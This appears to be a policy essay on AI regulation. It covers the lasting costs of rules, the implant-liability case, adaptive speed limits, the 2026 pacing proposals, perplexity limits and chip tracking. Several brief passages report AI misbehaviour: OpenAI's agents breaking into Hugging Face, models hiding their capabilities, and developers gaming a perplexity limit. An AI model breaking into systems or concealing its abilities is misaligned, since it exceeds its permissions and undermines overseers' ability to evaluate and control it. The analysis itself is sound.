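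- **The money spent on compliance.** Companies can't recover what they paid lawyers and testers, though some of the tests may still be useful.
- **Institutions and interests.** The agency has staff, auditors have clients, and licensed companies have fewer competitors. All of them have reasons to oppose repeal.
- **The benefits lost while the law stood.** A farmer who lost a crop to a blight that a delayed model would have identified doesn't get the crop back.

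Repealing a law removes its text but may not undo its effects. The damage a law does also depends on more than how long it lasts, since a law in force for three years can do much more damage than one in force for decades.

### Do rules persist?

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". Their example is nuclear power. They argue that regulation kept it from being cost-effective, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They give no data for this, and regulation is unlikely to be the only reason reactors became expensive. If they are even partly right, though, most of the loss is permanent, because relaxing the rules now would not reverse the deaths, and new plants would take years to build.

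Winter and Bullock still expect a truly transformative AI to need some regulation. They compare it to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would let private individuals buy.

Their other example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to anticipate the effects of home taping. The act set rules for digital audio recorders, but most of it soon became obsolete because people copied music on personal computers instead. The outdated rules therefore hindered few people. The act shows that legislators can badly misjudge where a technology is going, but it is weak evidence that their mistakes do lasting damage.

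The EU's AI Act had a similar problem with a definition. AI inside a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", and according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original wording was unclear and risked covering more systems than the danger justified. The new wording explains what counts as a safety function, which includes stopping elevator doors from closing on a passenger but not only shortening the wait for an elevator. The EU had to pass a new law to make this change, but it did so within two years of the AI Act's entry into force.

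The $100 million training-cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have become outdated even faster. Three months after the veto, DeepSeek estimated the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, about an eighteenth of the threshold. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

The threshold could still have been useful, since it would have covered the companies that spend the most. It would have missed cheaper models with similar abilities, leaving the public less protected but placing no extra burden on developers. Because the bill never became law, nobody knows how quickly California would have corrected the threshold.

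### An innovation slump that was never made up

The best-measured example of a lasting loss comes from lawsuits, not regulation. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had the money to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Many suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers of every kind, including those whose products were unrelated to the failures.

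Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the result would not just reflect the failed products. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents fell sharply even relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. This supports the explanation that American inventors lost access to materials, and makes it less likely that patients had lost interest in implants.

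Congress took eight years to fix the problem. Senators blocked bills in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed another in 1996. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting then took another four or five years to recover, and it never rose above its usual level to make up for the missing patents. Galasso and Luo conclude that the decline was "a real loss rather than a delay in investment".

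If patenting was 36 percent below normal for eight years and then recovered steadily over the next four and a half, the industry lost roughly 3.7 years' worth of implant patents. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, but they call the figure illustrative, and it doesn't fully account for the benefits of safer products.

They think something similar could happen in AI, where a few large companies may supply many small ones. If a court held a model's developer liable for every medical use of it, the developer might forbid medical uses. The developer would lose little revenue, but start-ups that had built medical products on the model would have nothing to sell. DuPont's own patenting didn't fall after 1990, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

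But the implant case is unusual. Galasso and Luo note that the two earlier large studies of liability, one of them their own, found that it increased innovation on average. In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they find that lawsuits reduced the number of new devices in the affected categories but didn't slow firms' patenting, and seem to have led firms to make safer devices. The damage in the 1990s came from unpredictable and potentially enormous liability that fell on suppliers with little to gain, and a duty to publish a safety plan is a very different kind of burden.

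### AI rules that governments have already undone

Governments have reversed or postponed several AI rules within a few years of writing them.

| Rule | What happened | Had it taken effect? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | The next administration revoked it | In part |
| US reporting rule for large training runs, proposed September 2024 | It stalled | No |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it in May 2025 | Barely |
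| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | The EU moved the start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 | No |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | The EU moved the start from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 | No |

The executive order was the easiest to undo, because a president can revoke an order without Congress's approval. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the order as "now-repealed".

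The fate of the reporting rule is less clear. It would have required companies to notify the government every quarter if they were training models or acquiring computing clusters above certain sizes. It was still only a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), a September story about the Commerce Department's agenda, still mentioned it. Because the proposal never bound anyone, it is weak evidence of how hard it is to undo a rule.

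The Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of some closed models' weights, shows that a government can stop enforcing a rule much faster than it can repeal it. On May 13, 2025, two days before some of the rule's requirements were due to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Formal repeal was supposed to follow. The department said it would rescind parts of the rule and issue a replacement, and in February 2026 it submitted a final rule for White House review. It withdrew the submission on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). If officials stop enforcing a rule without repealing it, their successors can start enforcing it again, so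 companies can't be sure that it is gone.

The EU's delay is the strongest evidence that legislators can change course, because it required the Parliament and the Council to amend a statute. The EU attributes the delay to late technical standards, slow progress in setting up national authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Developers of high-risk systems get 16 more months to comply for uses such as hiring, and 12 more for AI in regulated products.

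The amendment came too late to save companies all the expense of preparing. The EU published it on July 24, nine days before the first of the old deadlines, and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* warns that many organizations will have to revisit their compliance plans. A company that had prepared for August may have spent money a year earlier than it needed to, or unnecessarily if the EU later drops the requirement.

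The EU has postponed some expensive duties, but it hasn't shown that it can shrink an institution. It didn't delay its duties on frontier models, and it strengthened the office that enforces them. The amendment makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect and fine. It also directs the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff.

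Postponing a rule can have permanent effects too. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A longer delay therefore allows more systems to qualify for this exemption.

Most of the rules that governments undid had hardly begun to apply, so companies had not finished paying to comply and few people's jobs depended on enforcement. Nuclear regulation is decades old, which has given companies time to spend the money and regulators time to hire staff. AI rules may therefore be fairly easy to undo in their first two years but much harder after twenty.

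### Could rules entrench companies or governments?

Fixed compliance costs are harder on small companies. A $2 million annual audit takes 0.4 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 10 percent at one with $20 million. If the small company closes, repealing the audit law won't bring it back. In Galasso and Luo's study, the six largest patent holders lost proportionally less than other firms, perhaps because they could insure their suppliers or find foreign ones.

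The cost of audits is unlikely to determine which companies compete at the frontier, though. A rival that can match Anthropic's spending on computing power can easily afford a $2 million audit. Legislators can also exempt smaller firms, as California does from some duties. The EU's amendment lets all small and medium-sized providers use a simpler quality-management system previously limited to the very smallest.

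Licensing is more likely to entrench the leading developers. They could keep selling approved models while newcomers waited for permission, and officials might trust companies they already knew. Exempting small developers would reduce this problem, but it would also weaken the rule as cheaper training allowed them to build dangerous models.

The leading companies might become entrenched even without regulation, since they would gain money, customers and political influence as AI spread. Their support for safety tests doesn't show whether the tests would help them keep out competitors, because they may be worried about the risks, see a commercial advantage, or both.

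Regulation could also concentrate power in the state. Winter and Bullock describe a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, for the US government to ban private companies from working on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project. This would be far harder to reverse than a licensing law, because the officials who could end the government's monopoly would also control the most powerful technology in the country and might use it to stay in office. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, has proposed developing technologies that favor defense, partly to keep AI from becoming closed and centralized.

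More modest powers carry some of the same risk. A president who could suspend a model in an emergency might use that power against a company that had criticized him. Courts and time limits would make such abuse harder. A law that only requires companies to publish their safety plans gives officials much less power to misuse.

### Are light rules easier to reverse?

Some AI regulations are harder to undo than others. The text of a disclosure statute is as hard to repeal as the text of a licensing statute, since both need a majority, but the other three kinds of permanence vary a great deal between regulations.

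| Measure | Compliance money lost | Institutions and interests it creates | Benefits that stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Little, mostly staff time | Few | Few |
| **Required audits** | More, though some tests remain useful | Auditors who depend on the law for business | Few, unless audits delay releases |
| **Licensing** | Potentially a lot | A licensing agency, and companies it has already approved | Whatever delayed or rejected models would have done |
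| **Training ban** | Less on paperwork, but data centers may stand idle | Inspectors, and perhaps an international agreement | Whatever the untrained models would have done |

Light rules still have some permanent effects. If a company has to reveal how its safeguards work, repeal won't make the information secret again. Light rules can also grow, because once a reporting office exists, a legislature can give it more powers, as the EU did with its AI Office. They may also last longer because they annoy fewer people. When the EU postponed its heavier duties, core transparency duties still took effect on August 2, 2026, as Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) points out. But a rule that costs little to follow does little damage if it lasts too long.

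The earlier example of a law that costs 10 and prevents harm worth either 0 or 30 can show how much reversibility matters. When waiting made a fifth of the harm impossible to prevent, passing the law today was worth 5 and waiting was worth 7, so the legislature waited. That calculation assumed that the whole cost was sunk. Suppose instead that the legislature passes the law today, learns whether the harm is real, and may repeal the law if it isn't. Let r be the chance that it repeals a needless law, and s the share of the cost that repeal saves. Passing the law today is then worth

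5 + 5rs,

which is more than 7 if r × s is above 0.4.

Suppose two laws each cost 10 over ten years, ignoring interest. A disclosure law costs 1 to set up and 0.9 a year. Repealing it after two years saves 7.2, or 72 percent, so the legislature should pass it now if the chance that it would repeal a needless law is at least 56 percent. A licensing law costs 6 to set up and 0.4 a year. Repealing it after two years saves only 32 percent, so the legislature should wait even if it is certain to repeal a needless law. Repeal is also uncertain, because the agency and the licensed companies would probably fight it.

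If waiting would put more than a third of the harm beyond prevention, though, the legislature should still pass either law now.

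## Could governments limit the pace of AI instead of choosing between stop and go?

Making a law easy to repeal limits the damage from regulating too early. A government can also limit that damage with a rule that tightens or loosens as evidence arrives, which slows a technology without stopping it. MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study such a rule in *Technology Speed Limits*.

Their model has one firm and one regulator. The firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be safe or dangerous, and nobody can scale it back down. People learn about the danger both as the technology grows and as time passes. Some facts require both scale and time to discover, such as a side effect that appears only after people have used a product for years. The firm gains more than society if the technology works, or suffers less if it doesn't, so it tends to go too fast. The firm may also know things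 the regulator doesn't.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period. The regulator revises the cap as she learns more, and the firm can always go slower.

### A three-year example

Suppose AI agents could run the power grid of one city, one state or the whole country, and no place that adopts them can go back. There is a one-in-three chance that the agents have a dangerous flaw. If they do, each year of use has a 50 percent chance of exposing it, no matter how many places use them. Under a ban, nobody would learn whether the flaw exists.

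| Where the agents run the grid | Yearly result if safe | Yearly result if flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One city | +12 | −6 |
| One state | +24 | −24 |
| The whole country | +36 | −60 |

The regulator should set the cap at one city in the first year. If no flaw has appeared by the second year, the chance that there is one has fallen to 20 percent, and she should raise the cap to one state. If none has appeared by the third year, the chance is 11 percent, and she should allow the whole country. If a flaw appears, she should freeze the cap.

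| Policy | Expected total over three years |
|---|---|
| A ban | 0 |
| The whole country from the first year | 12 |
| One city for all three years | 18 |
| One city, then one state, then the country, whatever happens | 18 |
| One state for all three years | 24 |
| The adaptive speed limit | 33 |

The fixed schedule allows the same growth as the adaptive limit when the news is good, but it is worth 15 less because it lets growth continue after a flaw appears. So nearly half of the benefit in this example comes from the regulator's ability to change the cap.

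After a clean first year, a national rollout would bring 16.8 on average in the second year, and a rollout to one state only 14.4. The regulator should still stop at one state, because she will know more in a year and can't undo a national rollout. Arrow and Fisher's planner left the valley wild for the same reason. The loss from rushing would be small here, though. Going from one city straight to the whole country after one clean year is worth 32.

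A firm that received all the benefits but bore only a quarter of the harm would put the agents in charge of the whole country at once if the law allowed it, and society would then get 12 instead of 33.

### Why a cap gives the best guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which policy does best in the worst case when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how much it stands to gain. Their first theorem proves that the best policy is the cap the regulator would follow if she ran the technology herself with only her own information.

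In the example, the cap guarantees society an expected total of at least 33. No policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Under the cap, the firm can depart from the regulator's plan only by going slower, and it will do so only if it expects faster growth to turn out badly. Since the firm takes the harm less seriously than society does, society would then want it to go slower too. For instance, if the firm's engineers already knew whether the agents were flawed, the firm would release only safe ones, and society's expected total would rise to 48 even if the regulator didn't know what the engineers had found.

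A tax alone can't give this guarantee, because however high the regulator sets it, some firm might expect enough profit to pay it and expand anyway.

In symbols, let v be society's result in a given year. The firm's result is g(v), where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 that curves upward or is a straight line. In the example, the firm keeps all of each gain and a quarter of each loss. Let μ be the probability that the technology is safe. At level l, society expects

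V(μ, l) = μ × v(safe, l) + (1 − μ) × v(dangerous, l).

The regulator chooses a series of caps, none lower than the one before, to make the discounted sum of V as large as possible on average. The proof depends on comparing a low level a with a higher level b. If U is what the firm expects, then

V(a) − V(b) ≥ [U(a) − U(b)] / g′(0),

where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero, and the values at b are averages over what the firm might learn on the way up. If the firm prefers the lower level, the right side is positive, so the left side must be positive too, and society also prefers the lower level.

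In the final year, moving from one city to one state adds 12 if the agents are safe. If they are flawed, society loses 18, of which the firm bears 4.5. The firm will hold back only if it thinks the chance of a flaw is above 73 percent, while society would want it to hold back above 40 percent. The firm therefore never stops when society would want it to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo then extend the comparison across periods to cover a firm that goes slowly now in case bad news arrives later.

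### Why the regulator would keep to it

Many policies look sensible when a government announces them but less so when it has to carry them out. If a regulator threatens to shut down a useful technology for ten years after any violation, firms may doubt the threat. Economists call a policy time-consistent if the regulator will still want to follow it later, whatever has happened in the meantime.

A policy can fail this test because the firm changes its behavior now to influence the regulator's next decision. It can also fail because the firm's choices reveal what kind of firm it is, and the regulator is left with precautions against firms she now knows she isn't facing. Or the regulator may no longer have a reason to continue the policy once the technology has grown.

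The second theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Any policy with that guarantee must include the same cap, but it could also include payments. For example, the regulator could charge a fee and refund it only to firms that grew to the cap. A firm with private evidence of a flaw would then have a reason to keep growing. The regulator would later want to drop the refund so that such a firm could stop without losing money. Once she removes every payment of this kind, the policy that remains is the cap alone.

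The result also holds when people can make the technology safer over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo show this with a model in which a dangerous technology becomes safe at some rate, which may be lower if the technology has already spread widely. Waiting then lets the regulator learn more and gives engineers time to fix the problems they find.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not include rival countries. If people abroad can build the same technology and its dangers cross borders, an American cap prevents only part of the harm, while Americans give up all the benefits of going faster. The best cap might then be higher, or a cap might be worth having only as part of an agreement with other countries.

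Enforcement is perfect in the model. The regulator always sees how far the technology has grown, and the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite. A real regulator could easily see public releases, but much of what worries AI researchers happens inside companies, where developers use unreleased AI models to build the next ones. The regulator in the model can also change the cap freely every period. New York's law will have taken 22 months to go from introduction to enforcement, so a legislature that wanted the cap adjusted often would probably have to let an agency set it.

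The guarantee also requires the firm and society to agree on which outcomes are good, though not on how good they are. A firm that profits from every outcome would always grow to the cap, and society would still get its 33. But a firm that profited only from the dangerous version might hold back the safe one and push the dangerous one, and the guarantee would fail.

Finally, the "level" of the technology is a single number that everyone can observe, which in the grid example is the number of places using the agents. Nobody has an equally good measure for frontier AI.

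Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

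### The pacing proposals of 2026

American officials have already slowed some releases case by case. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. This approach lets officials respond to evidence, but companies can't know in advance how fast they may go.

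In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By the time Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 of them had signed it. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. They did not ask for a slower pace yet, so the letter has no proposed cap to compare with the model's.

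In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, Amodei (2026) still opposed a pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he outlined a federal law that would include a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. The limit would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

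A waiting period of this kind limits how often AI can speed up its own development. Suppose developers need each model to help build the next. If a model takes 120 days to build, a 90-day wait makes each cycle 75 percent longer. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. Even if building took no time, a developer could complete only about four cycles a year. The rule therefore slows development by a larger proportion as building gets faster. But it doesn't limit how much each model can improve on the last, and developers could keep working with older models while they waited.

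Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which would allow up to 26 cycles a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Anthropic also postponed training its next AI model by at least six weeks and used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That fits the version of the model in which waiting allows repairs, although the number alone doesn't show how serious the issues were.

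On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to an adaptive speed limit. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as people become more confident in safety methods and as human abilities grow (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

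| Proposal | What it slows | When developers may go further | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The growth of one technology | When evidence from use or time is good enough | A regulator |
| Amodei's waiting period | The use of a new model to build the next | After 60 to 90 days | Congress |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | When safeguards are adequate | Labs, by agreement |

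Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't endorse, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. A government could slow the training of new models, their use in research, the search for better methods, or public release. Slowing release alone would give hospitals and software companies time to prepare, but it would do little about a model that its developer was already using to build a stronger one.

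### Can perplexity measure the level of AI?

OpenAI's suggested measure for its limits is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit would bar developers from training a model with a perplexity below a set number. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

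OpenAI's chief scientist argues for using perplexity as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Most of a model's abilities draw on what it learned by predicting a huge amount of text, so progress at prediction should show how AI as a whole is advancing. Compute thresholds lose their effect as training methods improve, but a limit on perplexity would still apply, because a better method lowers perplexity even if the developer uses no more compute. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

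Such a limit would be hard to set in advance, as OpenAI's own figures show. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 of the company's models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, developers would take about one year to reach a limit that would have taken them seven years at the old rate.

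Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that perplexity misses much of a model's capability because it covers only pre-training, not the later reinforcement learning that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. A limit on perplexity would treat models with similar losses alike, even if their capabilities differed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal but whose capability scores were 127 and 149.

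Kaplan also warns that a limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as for the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of frontier AI under a limit, ten months of progress would take about 19 months, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 29. The slowdown could be smaller, because labs would put more effort into the training that the limit didn't cover.

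Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any word containing Z, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed how it split text into pieces or trained its model to predict several words at once, since it could have honest reasons for doing either.

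A limit could also lead to a sudden jump later. Labs might keep inventing better training methods without using them, then apply them all at once when the limit rose. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, the regulator could release that progress gradually, but a company that broke the agreement or a spy who stole the methods wouldn't wait for the regulator. Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting research on training methods too. They still support the current proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a flawed standard would give some extra time and labs could improve it.

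These objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. A government could combine it with tests of what finished models can do, which would capture the effects of reinforcement learning. But developers discover many abilities late, and models are getting better at hiding what they can do. Lorica would also track AI's share of the work of building new models. That may be the most relevant number for Amodei's speed limit, but companies would have to report it themselves.

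### Who would benefit from a slower pace?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would serve its own interests. Sacks had already argued in September that labs don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

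The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A rich developer can afford risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the company more easily than a newcomer can. A waiting period mainly holds back whoever has the strongest model, while competitors can use the time to catch up. Anthropic would give up part of its lead if the law applied only to models that advanced the frontier, but the leaders would keep their positions for longer if the law slowed everyone equally.

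Sacks is right that a lab can slow down alone, as Anthropic has done. But Amodei notes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that waited 90 days each time could quickly fall behind. This is why the employees ask for coordination in their letter. Anthropic may have chosen 14 days for the same reason, though it may also simply not have wanted to wait longer.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports this objection. Their regulator needs a cap because the firm doesn't weigh all the harm to society, and she sets the cap by taking all of that harm into account. If the labs choose the limits themselves, the model doesn't guarantee that society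 will be any better off than with no limits.

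## What can governments build now to keep later choices open?

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can adjust her cap because she sees the evidence, understands it and has the power to act on it. A government without these abilities may have to choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate well later.

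They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop "transformative" AI within ten years, changing society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such AI could do, what its risks and benefits would be, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the ability to provide that oversight.

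Advocates of preparing now would avoid detailed rules today because it is uncertain what AI will do, but they don't want to simply wait because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes time. If a government could assemble a competent agency in a month, it could wait to start until a danger was clear. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire about nine months after the governor signed the law, which suggests that governments can't move that fast. Bullock (2026) argues more briefly that even a small chance of transformative AI within about 15 years is enough to justify preparing.

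### What each measure keeps open

| Measure | Later choice it keeps open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Which risks to legislate on, with help from outside researchers | Staff time, and trade secrets if the duty is too broad |
| Confidential reports to an agency | Whether to respond to a danger that companies can't safely publicize | Little for companies, but the agency must protect what it collects |
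| Audits | Whether to keep relying on companies' own safety plans | Fees, and giving outsiders access to secrets |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether to investigate a danger that a company has hidden | Some frivolous lawsuits and leaked secrets |
| Government testing | Whether to restrict a particular model | Public money and scarce experts |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Which developers and models the rules cover | Less control by elected legislators, and less certainty for companies |

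Winter and Bullock think reporting to an agency would place almost no burden on companies. They estimate that the federal reporting rule that stalled after 2024 would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the rule but did not object to its basic idea. The emails would have described safety test results and how each company protected its model weights, so an agency that collected them would have become a target for spies. Winter and Bullock would have the federal government collect the reports because most states can't handle such information securely.

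The whistleblower protections that California's SB 53 added cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer in another department who noticed a danger might have no protection unless the company was breaking a law, and a company could probably have released a model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos without breaking any. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to an appropriate agency.

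Government testing is the most expensive item because it depends on people whom AI companies also want to hire. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much as the United States gives its counterpart, CAISI. Despite this smaller budget, the US government has expanded its testing by signing agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

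Updatable definitions involve a more difficult trade-off, because an agency that can correct an outdated threshold can also change it to cover companies the legislature meant to leave alone. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 would have let regulators revise which models the bill covered. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed $100 million training-cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would never reach them. Even so, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, says the value of SB 53 will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

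### Keeping the means of control from disappearing

A government could follow all this advice and still find, once it decided to halt AI development, that it no longer could. Barnett makes five recommendations to prevent that:

1. **Track existing chips.** Governments should find stockpiles, act against smuggling and require the next generation of AI chips to prove their location in order to work. They could also limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centers instead.
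2. **Keep chip production concentrated.** Countries that make chip-manufacturing equipment should export it only to places likely to accept inspections later.
3. **Develop ways to monitor chips.** Inspectors need to be able to tell whether chips are training a model or just running one, even if a foreign government is trying to deceive them. Current methods are mostly prototypes.
4. **Track AI capabilities.** Companies should have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and chip stockpiles. Governments could also place permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.
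5. **Engage in diplomacy.** The United States and China could start by telling each other where their major data centers are and how capable their unreleased models have become.

The two programs overlap most on information. Both include reporting duties, whistleblower protection and audits. Winter and Bullock also want to protect model weights from theft, since a government can't control a model that a rival has stolen. They would start with voluntary security standards and make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

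Winter and Bullock differ from Barnett mainly over hardware: they mostly prepare a government to decide, while he also tries to preserve the means of carrying out one particular decision. Delay does more lasting damage to his program. A legislature that passes an audit law a year late loses a year of audits, but it can still audit the next model. If it requires location tracking a year late, it may never find the chips that companies sold in the meantime. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, that delay would double the number of untracked chips.

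Barnett says his measures would cost relatively little today, but they would be more burdensome than paperwork. A university that wanted its own chips might have to rent time in someone else's data center instead. If a chip works only while its location can be verified, whoever runs the tracking system may be able to switch the chip off. A government could abuse that power much more easily than a right to read safety reports.

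Barnett's list also has a large gap, because nothing in it would slow improvements in training methods or stop a company from training a dangerous model. He grades both as almost impossible to reverse. As training comes to need less hardware, dangerous training runs would eventually fit in clusters too small for a government to track. His recommendations would therefore keep the option to halt AI open for longer, but not indefinitely.

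### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a strict rule now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Winter and Bullock call such rules "if-then commitments". For example, a law might require licenses only once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help.

A licensing law that takes effect only when a trigger is met is easy to reverse before then, because companies have spent little on compliance and no agency or licensed company depends on it. Afterwards it is as hard to undo as any other licensing law. If legislators can't agree, they can't pass an ordinary law, but a triggered law still takes effect when its trigger is met unless they vote to stop it.

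In the earlier example, a law costs 10 and prevents harm worth either 0 or 30, with equal chances. Passing it today was worth 5. Waiting was worth 5.1 if there was an 80 percent chance at each step that evidence would arrive, that legislators would pay attention to it, and that they would act in time. Suppose legislators instead pass a triggered law today, and the trigger detects harm 80 percent of the time when it exists but gives a false alarm 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. That law is worth 7, more than waiting, because it doesn't need another vote to take effect. If the trigger detects harm only 60 percent of the time, with the same false alarm rate, the law is worth 5, the same as an ordinary law passed today.

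The quality of the trigger therefore matters a great deal. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using training compute to trigger a pause. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous capabilities because officials can measure it objectively and act before a model exists, while tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

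Better training methods make any fixed compute threshold outdated, so one proposal is to have a panel of experts revise it regularly. The panel would track how models score on a broad set of tests. If a new model matched an older one's scores with a tenth of the compute, the panel could lower the threshold. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's thresholds without going through the full legislative process.

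The panel would still be reacting to models that already existed. If it met once a year and the compute needed for a dangerous model fell 10-fold a year, a threshold that was right at one meeting would be ten times too high by the next. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin, but a tenfold margin would also stop many harmless training runs.

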